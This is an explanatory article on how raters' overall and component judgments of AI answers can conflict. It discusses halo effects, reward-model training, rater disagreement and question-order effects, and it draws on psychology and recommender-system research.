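# Inconsistency between overall and component judgments in human feedback data

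## Overall and component judgments, and how they can conflict

Companies that build chatbots and similar AI systems pay people, called annotators or raters, to judge the systems' answers, and use those judgments to train and test new models. A rater may give an overall judgment, which is either a score for a whole answer or a choice between two answers. A rater may also give component judgments, each covering one aspect of an answer, such as correctness, clarity or safety.

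The same person often gives an overall judgment and component judgments within a few minutes, and the two can conflict. A rater may find answer A more correct than answer B and no worse in any other respect, and still choose B. Or the rater may like B so much that they give every aspect of it full marks, including the part that B gets wrong. Psychologists call it the halo effect when a general impression, or one striking trait, influences the ratings of separate aspects. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their men.

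### From human ratings to a trained model

Many of these judgments are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers that people would probably prefer. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model towards higher scores. People read few of these answers, so the scores used in training depend on what the reward model learned from the raters, including their mistakes.

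The judged answers collected midway through this process form a preference dataset. Developers like comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on the relative choice and keep any separate scores as supporting data. Developers often discard even the strength of the choice. Some early projects let raters express a preference on an eight-point scale, then trained only on which answer they preferred.

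*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset, built at NVIDIA, of 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Under the guidelines, annotators first scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five axes: correctness and completeness (as one axis), coherence and clarity, simple versus complex language, succinct versus verbose language, and overall helpfulness. They then said which answer was better and by how much. They were supposed to base this choice on the overall helpfulness scores first, then correctness, then clarity, with length and complexity as tie-breakers. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team averaged the three verdicts that agreed most.

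### One question, two answers

Suppose a user asks which years are leap years and why leap years exist. Answer A gives the full rule in one dense paragraph. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a year ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. Answer B gives a tidy list with examples but says that every fourth year is a leap year, which is wrong for 1900. Both briefly explain why the calendar needs the extra day. One rater scores the answers from 1 to 5 and chooses A.

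| | Correctness (c1) | Clarity (c2) | Completeness (c3) | Overall (O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Here O stands for the overall judgment and c1 to ck for the component judgments, with k = 3. An aggregation rule is the rule, stated or inferred, that combines the components into O. The simplest is a weighted sum:

O = w1 × c1 + w2 × c2 + w3 × c3

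This rater's scores fit a rule that gives correctness half the weight and the other two components a quarter each, which yields 4.25 for A and 3.25 for B, rounding to 4 and 3. Equal weights would also favour A, by 4.0 to about 3.7. But A leads by 3 points on correctness (weight w1) and trails by 2 on clarity (weight w2), so under any rule of this form A wins only when 3 × w1 is larger than 2 × w2. Another rater could give the same component scores and choose B without being inconsistent, if they treated clarity as more than one and a half times as important as correctness, although that would be a strange priority for a question about the calendar.

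The components overlap a little. Answer B leaves out the exception for century years, and a strict rater might legitimately lower both its correctness and completeness ratings for that one omission.

### How the choice reaches the reward model

Reward models usually learn from choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability that one answer is preferred. If the reward model gives the two answers the scores r(A) and r(B), then

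P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

Training lowers a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The rater chose A, so the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. Had the rater chosen B, the penalty would have been −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training would have adjusted the two scores about 2.7 times as strongly. Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore change it more than labels to which it gave a high probability, even when the low-probability labels are mistakes.

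This calculation does not use the component ratings, so the reward model learns to reward correctness only to the extent that correctness influences the raters' choices.

### Four patterns of conflict

People use "inconsistent" for several different things in rating data. Four patterns deserve separate names because they have different causes and a developer should respond to them differently. Small changes to the leap-year scores can produce each pattern. The scores are always listed in the order correctness, clarity, completeness.

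| Pattern | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Component ratings move together too closely | The rater gives B 5, 5, 5 and A 3, 3, 3, although B has the rule wrong. |
| Dominance violation | The rater gives A 5, 3, 4 and B 2, 3, 4, then chooses B. |
| Overall verdict that the components do not explain | Scores of 5, 3, 4 against 2, 5, 4 lead the rater to the first answer in one pair and to the second answer in another. |
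| Group conflict among consistent raters | One rater puts A 3 points ahead on every component and chooses A. Two raters put B 1 point ahead on every component and choose B. A leads on every average, yet B wins the vote. |

When a rater gives an answer similar scores on different components, it is hard to tell from a single pair whether the scores reflect bias, because good qualities often occur together. Someone who knows a subject well, for example, also tends to explain it clearly. This real correlation is called true halo, and the extra correlation that raters introduce is called illusory halo. Illusory halo does the most harm when a developer uses component ratings as separate signals, for example by training one reward model for correctness and another for clarity. If both sets of ratings mainly record how much the rater liked the answer, the two models learn largely the same thing,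 and the correctness model learns to give high scores to well-formatted mistakes.

A dominance violation occurs when a rater scores one answer at least as high as another on every component and higher on at least one, yet prefers the other. A single pair is enough to identify a violation, without assuming how the rater weights the components, because no rule that rewards higher component scores could produce that choice. The test works only for components on which a higher score is better. The succinct-to-verbose axis in HelpSteer3-Preference describes an answer without grading it, so a higher score on it does not count toward dominance. Training on a dominance violation raises the reward model's score for the answer with the worse component scores. To fit that preference, the model has to reward some feature of the answer, and length or layout will often be the easiest to learn.

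Sometimes no fixed rule predicts a rater's overall choices from that rater's own component scores. This may be visible only across many pairs, because each pair can look reasonable on its own. One cause is that raters' choices vary over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The sample is small, and choices about personalised answers may be less stable than choices about facts, but the result is a reason not to assume that a rater's verdicts are fixed. Such random variation limits how accurate a reward model can become. The other likely cause is a missing component, a factor that affects the verdict but was not scored. In that case, the reward model will learn the factor even though nobody has named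 it.

The group conflict arises only from combining raters. All three raters in the table chose the answer they had scored higher, yet the averaged data appear to contain a dominance violation. A developer who deletes that row as an error discards three sound judgments. Replacing the averages with majority votes does not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no systematic procedure resolves such conflicts in general.

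### Conflicts that are not errors

When overall and component judgments conflict, the mistake, if there is one, often lies in the list of components rather than with the rater. A rater might choose response B over a higher-scoring response A because A is condescending, and a form that covers only correctness, clarity and completeness has no place to record that. The overall choice then conflicts with the component scores, even though the choice is sensible and the rater scored each component honestly.

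Some projects deliberately allow overall judgments to differ from component scores. Wang and colleagues told annotators that the overall score should reflect all the other axes plus any relevant quality those axes had not captured. They also told annotators to lean slightly towards the shorter answer when two seemed tied. An annotator who follows these instructions will sometimes prefer one of two answers with identical component scores, and an audit that treats every preference the components don't explain as an error will wrongly flag that annotator.

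Overall ratings may reflect qualities that a list of components leaves out. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines this in PRISM, a public dataset in which people first said how much they cared about attributes such as factuality and safety, then rated several models' answers to their own prompts. The survey did not mention length, formatting or refusals. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. Of the text measures used as proxies for the surveyed attributes, relevance to the prompt had the strongest association, at 3.7 points.

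These figures probably overstate the gap. Chen and colleagues measured the surveyed attributes with crude text statistics, such as a count of cautionary phrases for safety, and most of those statistics tracked people's own perceptions poorly. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, so length may influence their judgments partly through an attribute that was on the list. Even so, it is risky for a developer to assume that a short list of named qualities covers what people reward. An omission would show up in cases where overall and component judgments conflict, which is a good reason to read some of them before deleting any.

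### Disagreement between raters

Conflicts between overall and component judgments differ from the more familiar problem of raters disagreeing with each other, which is very common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two human-labelled datasets and found that annotators disagreed over which answer was better in about 39% of pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In one of those datasets, MultiPref, two experts judged each pair, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that they disagreed 50.1% of the time.

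None of those raters need be inconsistent. Two people can agree on every component score in the leap-year example and prefer different answers only because one cares more about correctness and the other about clarity. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among seven people who judged 21 pairs on which language models had disagreed. They agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time and on comparisons of single attributes 92.8% of the time. The percentages will not carry over to ordinary data, because the pairs were few and selected for being contentious, but the results show that people can agree on the attributes of two answers and still prefer different ones.

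Raters can also agree with each other while contradicting their own component scores. If three raters all score A higher on every component but choose B overall, they agree perfectly, yet each has committed a dominance violation. Inter-rater agreement statistics cannot detect this. HelpSteer3-Preference reports a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.89 after the team removed outlying verdicts and pairs with large disagreements. This is high agreement, but it does not measure whether the annotators' choices fit their own component scores.

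Inconsistency within one rater and disagreement between raters also call for different remedies. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether a rater's answers express a stable preference before deciding how to combine different people's preferences. When they filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Disagreement between consistent raters may instead reflect real differences in values, which a developer might want to preserve, or it may come from the wording. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each applies their own meaning consistently, a consistency check won't detect the difference.

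To tell these cases apart, a developer needs each rater's overall and component judgments, but *Whose Gold?* notes that datasets with several annotators per item rarely keep each annotator's labels separate. PRISM links every rating to a person, but it assigned only one participant to each conversation. Its data can therefore show a conflict within one person's judgments, but not whether a second person would have judged the same answers differently.

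## Telling a halo effect from a real correlation

Suppose the correctness and clarity ratings in a preference dataset have a correlation of 0.8. Together they carry much less information than two independent ratings would, because you can make a fair guess at an answer's correctness rating from its clarity rating. The correlation alone doesn't show why the ratings are related. Raters may have let one judgment influence the other, or the models that write clearly may also get their facts right.

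Less obviously, ratings of two qualities can correlate because the features a rater likes for each tend to occur together. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, illustrate this with two students rating other men. A football player likes a hearty manner and a muscular build, while a drama student likes wit and a lean look. If hearty men tend to be muscular and witty men tend to be lean, each student's ratings of likability and looks will correlate, although the two give top marks to completely different men and neither lets one judgment affect the other. Similarly, if AI answers with worked steps usually have headings, an annotator who counts worked steps towards correctness and headings towards clarity will produce correlated ratings.

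### Thorndike's cadets

In 1907, before the halo effect had a name, Wells published *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit*, for which members of Columbia University's English Graduate Club graded authors on separate literary qualities. Sahoo, in *Experiments with Multi-component Rating Collaborative Filtering for Improved Recommendation*, credits Wells with first noticing that raters drift towards judging general merit when they are supposed to judge one quality at a time. Wells thought the error was probably not serious and could not see how to avoid it.

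Thorndike took the halo effect more seriously in 1920, because the correlations in military ratings were so high. Bingham and Freyd give the main figures in their 1926 textbook *Procedures in Employment Psychology*. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets on the army's scale, intelligence correlated 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. When eight judges rated the same men, the average correlation between general ability as an officer and flying ability, a highly specialised skill, was 0.67.

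Thorndike argued that the real qualities could not be so closely related. According to Sahoo, he put the true correlation between general and technical ability at no more than 0.25, even after correcting for attenuation. Attenuation is the weakening of a correlation by random error in the measurements:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

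Reliability here means the share of a measure's variation that is not random error. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.64, a true correlation of 0.25 will appear as 0.16. Because random error lowers correlations, it cannot explain why the ratings correlated as highly as 0.67. Thorndike concluded that the raters had inflated the correlation.

The argument depends on knowing roughly what the true correlation is. It is most convincing for pairs of traits like those in Thorndike's examples, such as physique and intelligence. In another of his examples, students' ratings of their teachers' voices correlated 0.50 with their ratings of the teachers' interest in community service. The argument is much weaker for correctness and completeness in AI answers, because these should be related and nobody can say in advance how closely. Thorndike himself regretted having no objective standard for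 measuring the size of the effect.

### Changing the impression while keeping the traits

Nisbett and Wilson designed an experiment that avoided the need for the missing standard. They told 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan that the study was testing whether ratings based on a short interview would resemble ratings from people who had taken the whole course. Each student watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian with a fairly strong accent in English. In one version he was warm and said he enjoyed class discussion. In the other he was cold, allowed little discussion, and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading otherwise. The students then rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent on a scale from extremely irritating to extremely appealing.

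Students' average liking for the lecturer was 5.48 on an 8-point scale in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold version. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found the same appearance and mannerisms irritating. The warm group was split about equally on whether his accent was appealing or irritating, but an overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating.

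He might have smiled more when playing the warm part. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions. These students could not hear his accent, which might have been milder in the warm interview, so the evidence is strongest for appearance.

The students did not know that this had happened. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether liking the lecturer had influenced their ratings of his traits, and most said that it had not. They asked another 56 the opposite question, whether his traits had influenced how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold lecturer said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. These students had the direction of influence backwards unless, as Nisbett and Wilson concede is possible, the traits were unattractive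 in themselves and really did lower their opinion of him. In that case, those who had seen the warm lecturer were wrong to treat the traits as neutral. When the experimenters pressed the students in conversation, most continued to deny any influence, some heatedly.

Annotators often write a short reason for their choice, such as "I chose A because it is more accurate." After this experiment, it is hard to treat that reason as evidence that the accuracy judgment came first. Annotators could sincerely give it even if they liked A first and rated its accuracy afterwards.

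Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall that is closer to rating AI answers than the lecturer example is, because its participants judged a text. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive woman had, and the gap was especially large when the essay was poor. The students had the whole essay in front of them, so they were not guessing about missing information.

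### What drives what

Researchers have used "halo" for several causal processes, and Balzer and Sulsky (1992) concluded in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* that the field had no agreed definition. Three accounts matter for rating data, and each can explain why a rater might give answer B in the leap-year example a 4 for correctness, although B gets the rule for 1900 wrong.

| Account | What happens to answer B | What a developer could change to test it |
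|---|---|---|
| General impression | The rater likes B as a whole, and this lifts every component rating. | How much the rater likes B, with its facts and layout unchanged |
| Salient component | The tidy list catches the rater's eye and lifts the correctness rating directly. | The layout, while checking whether correctness ratings move more than overall liking can explain |
| Poor discrimination | The rater treats "correct" and "complete" as nearly the same question. B briefly covers both parts of the question, so it scores well on both. | The definitions of the components |

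Beckwith, Kassarjian and Lehmann, in *Halo Effects in Marketing Research*, cite two older definitions of halo. A 1934 dictionary defines it as the influence of a general impression, and a 1965 textbook on industrial psychology defines it as the domination of all other traits by one. Nisbett and Wilson described their result as an effect of a global evaluation, but they varied the lecturer's warmth, which is also a striking trait, so their data fit either definition. The results of *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* also fit either one. In that experiment, students who were told in advance that a lecturer was warm rated him as more effective, more humorous and less irritable than students who were told that he was cold.

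These explanations call for different remedies. Better definitions should help a rater who confuses correctness with completeness, but they will do little for a rater who understands both terms and scores the answer too high on each because they like it overall.

Cooper's 1981 review, which Sahoo summarises, listed five sources of halo. A rater may know too little about what they are rating and fall back on a general impression. A rater may assume that components correlate with that impression or with a salient component. The components may be vaguely defined, so the same evidence seems to count for several of them. A rater may not make the effort to separate the components, or may not realise that halo is a risk. If time passes before the rating, the rater may forget details and fill the gaps with assumptions about which qualities usually go together. Most of these can occur in annotation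 work. For example, an annotator without legal training who judges a long answer on contract law knows too little to rate its correctness directly, and confident, fluent writing is the most obvious thing to go by.

Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?*, found little support in a laboratory study for the idea that halo is a habit of particular raters. The halo errors a rater made with one set of behaviours hardly predicted the errors the same rater made with another. The average stability coefficient was 0.20 when the behaviour varied and 0.18 when the people being rated varied too. Halo was moderately stable only when raters saw the same people doing the same things. A test batch of twenty answers may therefore be a poor predictor of how much halo an annotator will show on the next twenty, which would make it hard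 for a developer to screen out raters prone to halo.

### Does halo make ratings less accurate?

Observed correlations between components mix true and illusory halo. Researchers have nonetheless treated both as error in several indices. They have counted a small spread among one person's component ratings as halo, or looked for a single statistical factor that accounts for most of the variation. The spread index will label an answer that is excellent in every respect as "haloed" even if the rater makes no errors.

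Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research because of this problem. They considered every major element of the traditional view of halo wrong or problematic, including the belief that it is common and harmful. Part of their case came from an experiment in Murphy and Reynolds (1988), *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, in which raters watched sets of videotapes where the real correlations between dimensions of performance varied widely. The real correlations had only a small effect on the correlations in the ratings, and raters overestimated a correlation only where the real one was small.

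Lance, Fisicaro and LaPointe replied in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (1990). They reanalysed the Murphy and Reynolds data, along with data from another study, and argued that a rater can add halo even when the ratings correlate less than the true qualities do. Suppose two qualities truly correlate 0.8 and each rating has a reliability of 0.5. Without halo, by the attenuation formula, the ratings would correlate 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If they actually correlate 0.6, a researcher who compares 0.6 with 0.8 will conclude that the rater underestimated the relation, even though halo raised the correlation by 0.2. Human ratings always contain some random error, so this objection is serious, and halo may be more common than Murphy and colleagues allowed.

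Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the Relationship between True Halo and Halo Error in Performance Ratings*, later tested whether the amount of halo raters add depends on how strongly the qualities are actually correlated. They found no relationship, as the general-impression account predicts. If this carries over to AI answers, collecting answers whose qualities vary independently will make halo easier to see but won't make annotators less prone to it.

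Evidence that halo need not reduce accuracy has held up better. *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations* found that two measures of accuracy were higher where observed halo was higher, and concluded that so-called rater errors do not always indicate inaccurate ratings. In *Errors and Mistakes*, Funder (1987) draws a related distinction about judging people more generally. He defines an error as a departure from a researcher's model of how to judge, and a mistake as a wrong judgment about the real world.

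A short calculation shows how a halo effect could help. Suppose a rater's evidence about each of two components is half signal and half noise. If the rater scores each component on its own evidence, the ratings correlate 0.71 with the truth. Suppose instead that the rater averages the two pieces of evidence and gives both components that average, which is about the strongest halo possible.

| True correlation between the components | Accuracy when the rater scores them separately | Accuracy when the rater gives both the average |
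|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

When good qualities usually occur together, evidence of clarity is also weak evidence of correctness, and averaging the two judgments cancels some of the noise. But averaging gives both components the same rating, which cannot show that an answer is clearer than it is correct. Haloed ratings therefore fail for clear but mistaken answers like B, where a separate correctness rating would be useful.

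*Appraisal Ratings, Halo, and Selection* reports a field study of sales staff in which none of the three subscales of a customer service questionnaire correlated with supervisors' ratings about eight weeks later, but the overall scale built from them did. The paper presents this as support for the view that supervisors mostly record global impressions, and that these are useful measures of overall performance. Annotations with a halo effect may likewise be good enough for training one reward model on overall quality, even though they are poor signals of the separate components.

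### The bread case and the problem of two-way influence

Market researchers care about the direction of influence because a company that learns which attribute drives satisfaction will spend money on improving it. Beckwith and colleagues describe a case in which the same question came before a regulator. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that ITT Continental Baking had falsely presented Wonder Bread as more nutritious than competing white breads. Both sides agreed that some of the public believed this, but the company argued that its nutrition claims were not the reason. It said people liked the brand in general, because of its familiarity, price and heavy advertising, and therefore assumed that the bread was nutritious. The Commission eventually dismissed the charge on other grounds. A survey showing that people who liked the bread also rated it as nutritious could not have settled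 the dispute, because either explanation would lead to that result.

Liking and beliefs can also influence each other at the same time. In the notation used for the leap-year answers, with t for what a rater would say about a component on its own evidence, the two influences are

O = w1 × c1 + w2 × c2 + … + other influences

c = t + h × O + random error

where h is the strength of the halo. An analyst who estimates only the first equation can get the weights badly wrong. Suppose a rater's verdict depends on correctness and on whether the answer sounds friendly, which the form doesn't cover, and completeness has no effect on it at all. If halo makes the completeness rating rise with the verdict, that rating will absorb some of the friendliness and appear to have a positive weight. The developer will conclude that users want longer, fuller answers when they wanted a nicer tone. Beckwith and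 colleagues point to work from 1977 by Bemmaor and Huber on the need to estimate beliefs and attitudes together.

Estimating both equations requires an independent measure of t. Beckwith and Lehmann's 1975 study of halo in consumer attitudes averaged people's ratings of each object and treated the average as its true position. Huber and James objected in 1976 that this leaves a bias in place. If most people like an object, most of them inflate its ratings, which inflates the average, so popular objects get a larger boost than unpopular ones. The same objection applies to annotation projects that treat the mean of several correctness ratings as the truth. If four out of five annotators overrate B's correctness because they like its tidy list, averaging will preserve the error.

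Consumer findings differ on how large the halo effect is. The Roper Organization reported that drivers with lower gas mileage also found their seats less comfortable, which is hard to explain by engineering. Moore and James found very little halo when 34 students rated cars, even though the ratings covered both mileage and comfort. Beckwith and colleagues list low familiarity and vague or subjective attributes as likely causes of stronger halo, but they call these candidates because published results conflicted on them too.

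### Holding the overall rating fixed

One popular test checks whether component ratings are still correlated among answers that received the same overall rating. If general liking causes the correlation, it should disappear once liking no longer varies. The two simplest causal explanations predict opposite results for this test.

If the component ratings determine the overall rating, unrelated components can become negatively correlated among answers with the same overall rating. For example, 100 answers might each be good (1) or bad (0) on correctness and on clarity, with 25 answers for each of the four combinations. The two qualities are then unrelated. The overall rating is their sum, O = c1 + c2. Of the 50 answers with O = 1, 25 are good on correctness and bad on clarity, and the other 25 are the reverse, so the correlation among these answers is −1. The effect is weaker with more components.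 For k independent components of equal variance and weight, the correlation between any two, once their sum is fixed, is −1/(k − 1), or about −0.33 for four components.

In the second scenario, the overall rating influences the component ratings. The rater gives 50 answers a high overall rating and 50 a low one, then rates each component separately, matching the overall rating 80% of the time.

| Overall rating | Both good | Only correctness good | Only clarity good | Both bad |
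|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (50 answers) | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Low (50 answers) | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| All 100 answers | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 |

Across all 100 answers, correctness and clarity have a correlation of 0.36. Among the 50 answers with a high overall rating, they are uncorrelated. Clarity is good in 32 of the 40 answers with good correctness (80%) and in 8 of the 10 with bad correctness (also 80%).

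The test can therefore rule out an overall rating that is a plain sum of unrelated parts, but it cannot establish that the rater's liking drove the component ratings. A common cause in the answers themselves would produce the same pattern. If "overall rating" in the table were replaced with "real quality of the answer", and raters judged real quality accurately, the counts would be exactly the same.

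### The Yahoo! Movies ratings

Sahoo ran this kind of analysis on ratings from Yahoo! Movies, which let users grade a film's story, acting, visuals and direction, as well as the film overall, from A+ to F. The original data held 691,496 records. Sahoo kept the users with at least 20 ratings, which left 45,892 records from 1,058 people on 3,430 films, and converted the letter grades to a scale from 0 to 4.

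Sahoo measured how closely each pair of ratings was related by its mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one rating reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X, Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

The sum runs over every combination of grades. If two ratings are independent, P(x, y) equals P(x) × P(y), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. The film ratings gave these values:

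| | Story | Acting | Visuals | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Story | | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Acting | | | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Visuals | | | | 0.64 |

The Chow–Liu algorithm then finds the tree that captures the most dependence. A tree connects all the ratings without forming a loop. One way to build it is to add the strongest links first and skip any that would close a loop. Overall–visuals (0.92) comes first, then overall–story (0.88) and overall–acting (0.73). Story–visuals (0.72) is next, but the procedure skips it because story and visuals already connect through the overall rating. It skips acting–visuals (0.68) for the same reason. Overall–direction (0.66) completes the tree, in which all four components link to the overall rating and none link directly to each other.

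Direction only just joined the hub, since its link with visuals was 0.64. Sahoo reports that the same tree appeared in different random subsets of the data, so the result is probably not due to sampling error.

The correlations tell a similar story. On average, the four components correlated 0.78 with each other. Sahoo then computed partial correlations, which remove the part of a relation that a third variable can account for. For story and acting, which correlated 0.79 with each other and 0.87 and 0.83 with the overall rating, the calculation is

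(0.79 − 0.87 × 0.83) / √((1 − 0.87²) × (1 − 0.83²)) ≈ 0.25

The average over all pairs fell from 0.78 to 0.26. Psychologists had reported similar drops for workplace ratings. In a study by Landy and colleagues, which Sahoo cites, removing a global rating cut the median correlation among 15 job behaviours from 0.36 to 0.07.

The tree and the partial correlations are consistent with the general-impression theory of halo, as Sahoo says, but three things limit how strongly they support it.

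The search considered only trees in which each rating has at most one parent, meaning one other rating that directly influences it. A verdict built from four components would have four parents, so the search could not have returned that structure, however well it fit the data. The tree also implies that the components are independent once the overall rating is fixed, but they are not quite independent, since their average partial correlation is 0.26.

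The links in the tree also have no direction. Mutual information is the same from story to overall as from overall to story, and Sahoo notes that any of the five ratings could be the root without changing what the tree implies about independence.

Real common quality could produce almost the same numbers without any halo effect. Suppose good films tend to be good in every respect, so that the true components correlate at 0.78 with each other, and raters report them faithfully. Suppose also that a viewer's overall rating is the sum of the four components plus something unrelated, such as mood, that accounts for about 14% of its variation. Each component would then correlate at about 0.85 with the overall rating, which matches the average in Sahoo's data, and the partial correlations would be about 0.23, also close to the real results.

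The overall rating also seems less special when Sahoo's correlations are examined more closely. Holding it fixed leaves an average correlation of about 0.21 among story, acting and direction, while holding visuals fixed instead leaves about 0.30. Controlling for visuals therefore removes much of the correlation that controlling for the overall rating removes. This would happen if visuals were a salient trait that influenced how people rated the rest, or if visuals were simply a good indicator of how much money and skill went into a film.

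Sahoo still found the component ratings useful for predicting how users would rate films they had not yet rated. When trained on 2.5% of the data, a model that used all five ratings and the tree had an average error of 0.95 on the 0–4 scale, compared with 1.18 for a model that used only the overall rating. When trained on 90% of the data, the overall-only model did slightly better, at 0.67 against 0.70. A third model grouped similar users and films, then treated the five ratings as independent. It did worse than the tree model at both training sizes because it counted the same opinion several times. A developer who adds up scores from separate reward models for correctness, clarity and completeness risks the same double counting.

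*The Halo Effect in Multicomponent Ratings and Its Implications for Recommender Systems* (Sahoo, Krishnan and colleagues, 2012) also used the model to fill in component ratings that users had left blank. This could save annotators time, but it is risky for training data. If a correctness rating is predicted largely from the overall verdict, nobody will have checked the facts, and the rating will include any halo in the verdict.

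Telling a halo effect from a real correlation requires information from outside the rating form. Campbell and Fiske argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) that two different methods of measuring the same trait should agree better than one method's measurements of two different traits. For AI answers, the second method could be a fact-checker who sees only a list of the claims, without the answer's layout or tone. Suppose annotators' correctness ratings correlate 0.8 with their own clarity ratings but only 0.4 with the fact-checker's results. If the fact-checker is reliable enough that random error does not explain the low figure, the annotators are probably rating something other than correctness.

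## Choosing the order, number and wording of the questions

Every project has to design a rating form, though few can afford a fact-checker for every answer. The designers choose whether the overall question comes before or after the component questions, how many components to include, and whether to show them in a grid or one per screen. Survey researchers have studied such choices for decades, mostly with questions about people's own lives, and researchers who study online reviews have tested some of them on star ratings. These studies did not use AI answers, so developers can rely more on the direction of the effects than on their size.

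### Asking about the whole before or after its parts

In 1991, Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. In the main comparison, 100 people answered the two questions in random order. The answers correlated at 0.32 when the life question came first and at 0.67 when the relationship question came first. The researchers argued that people have no ready-made score for their life, so they build one from whatever comes to mind, which includes the relationship if they have just been asked about it. Psychologists call it assimilation when the answer about the whole moves towards the answer about the part. In *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, Schwarz and Strack claimed more generally that such reports are "judgments that individuals form on the spot" and do not reflect a stable inner state.

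In another version of the experiment, a sentence introduced the relationship and life questions as a pair, and the correlation fell to 0.18. Schwarz and colleagues explained this by the rules of ordinary conversation. If a colleague asks about your bad knee and then asks how your health is, you will probably leave out the knee because you have just covered it. People who leave the part out of the whole may then judge the rest against it, which is called contrast. Later summaries sometimes mix up these conditions. *When the Stars Shine Too Bright* (Schneider, Weinmann and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.18 as the correlation for asking about life first, but that figure comes from the version with the joint introduction.

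The same ambiguity can arise on an AI feedback form. An annotator who has just given answer B a 2 for correctness may take "How good is it overall?" to mean "How good is it otherwise?" and so ignore the wrong rule about leap years in the verdict. Form designers can easily rule this reading out by asking, much as the HelpSteer3 guidelines did, for a verdict that takes everything into account, including the qualities just rated.

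The order effect has not replicated well. FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the experiment, by the 2018 project Many Labs 2, and lists it as failed. Among 7,460 people, the correlation was 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. Most of these people had done other tasks beforehand, which might have obscured the effect, but among the 470 who started with these questions the correlation was 0.41 in both orders. The original experiment had about 50 people per order, too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A correlation of 0.32 among 50 people is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.55.

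On his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack cites a 2005 meta-analysis he wrote with Oishi and concludes that other researchers have found much weaker order effects than Schwarz and Strack did. *Life satisfaction and domain satisfaction* (2026), which pooled 98 samples with 252,647 people, found moderate to strong correlations between satisfaction with life and satisfaction with its parts. A high correlation between an overall rating and a component rating is therefore not evidence that question order produced it.

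Question order might still change how people weigh the parts, which a single correlation may not show. Saeki, Oishi and colleagues found in *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures* that Americans gave more weight than Japanese respondents to the best areas of their lives, particularly when they had rated the separate areas first.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to annotators. People have had years to form a view of their own life, and they are likely to think of their partner whether or not a survey mentions one. An annotator first saw the answer a few minutes ago and may have no settled opinion of it, so the earlier questions could influence the overall judgment more. Ratings of something recently seen or read are a closer comparison.

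### Seven experiments on star ratings

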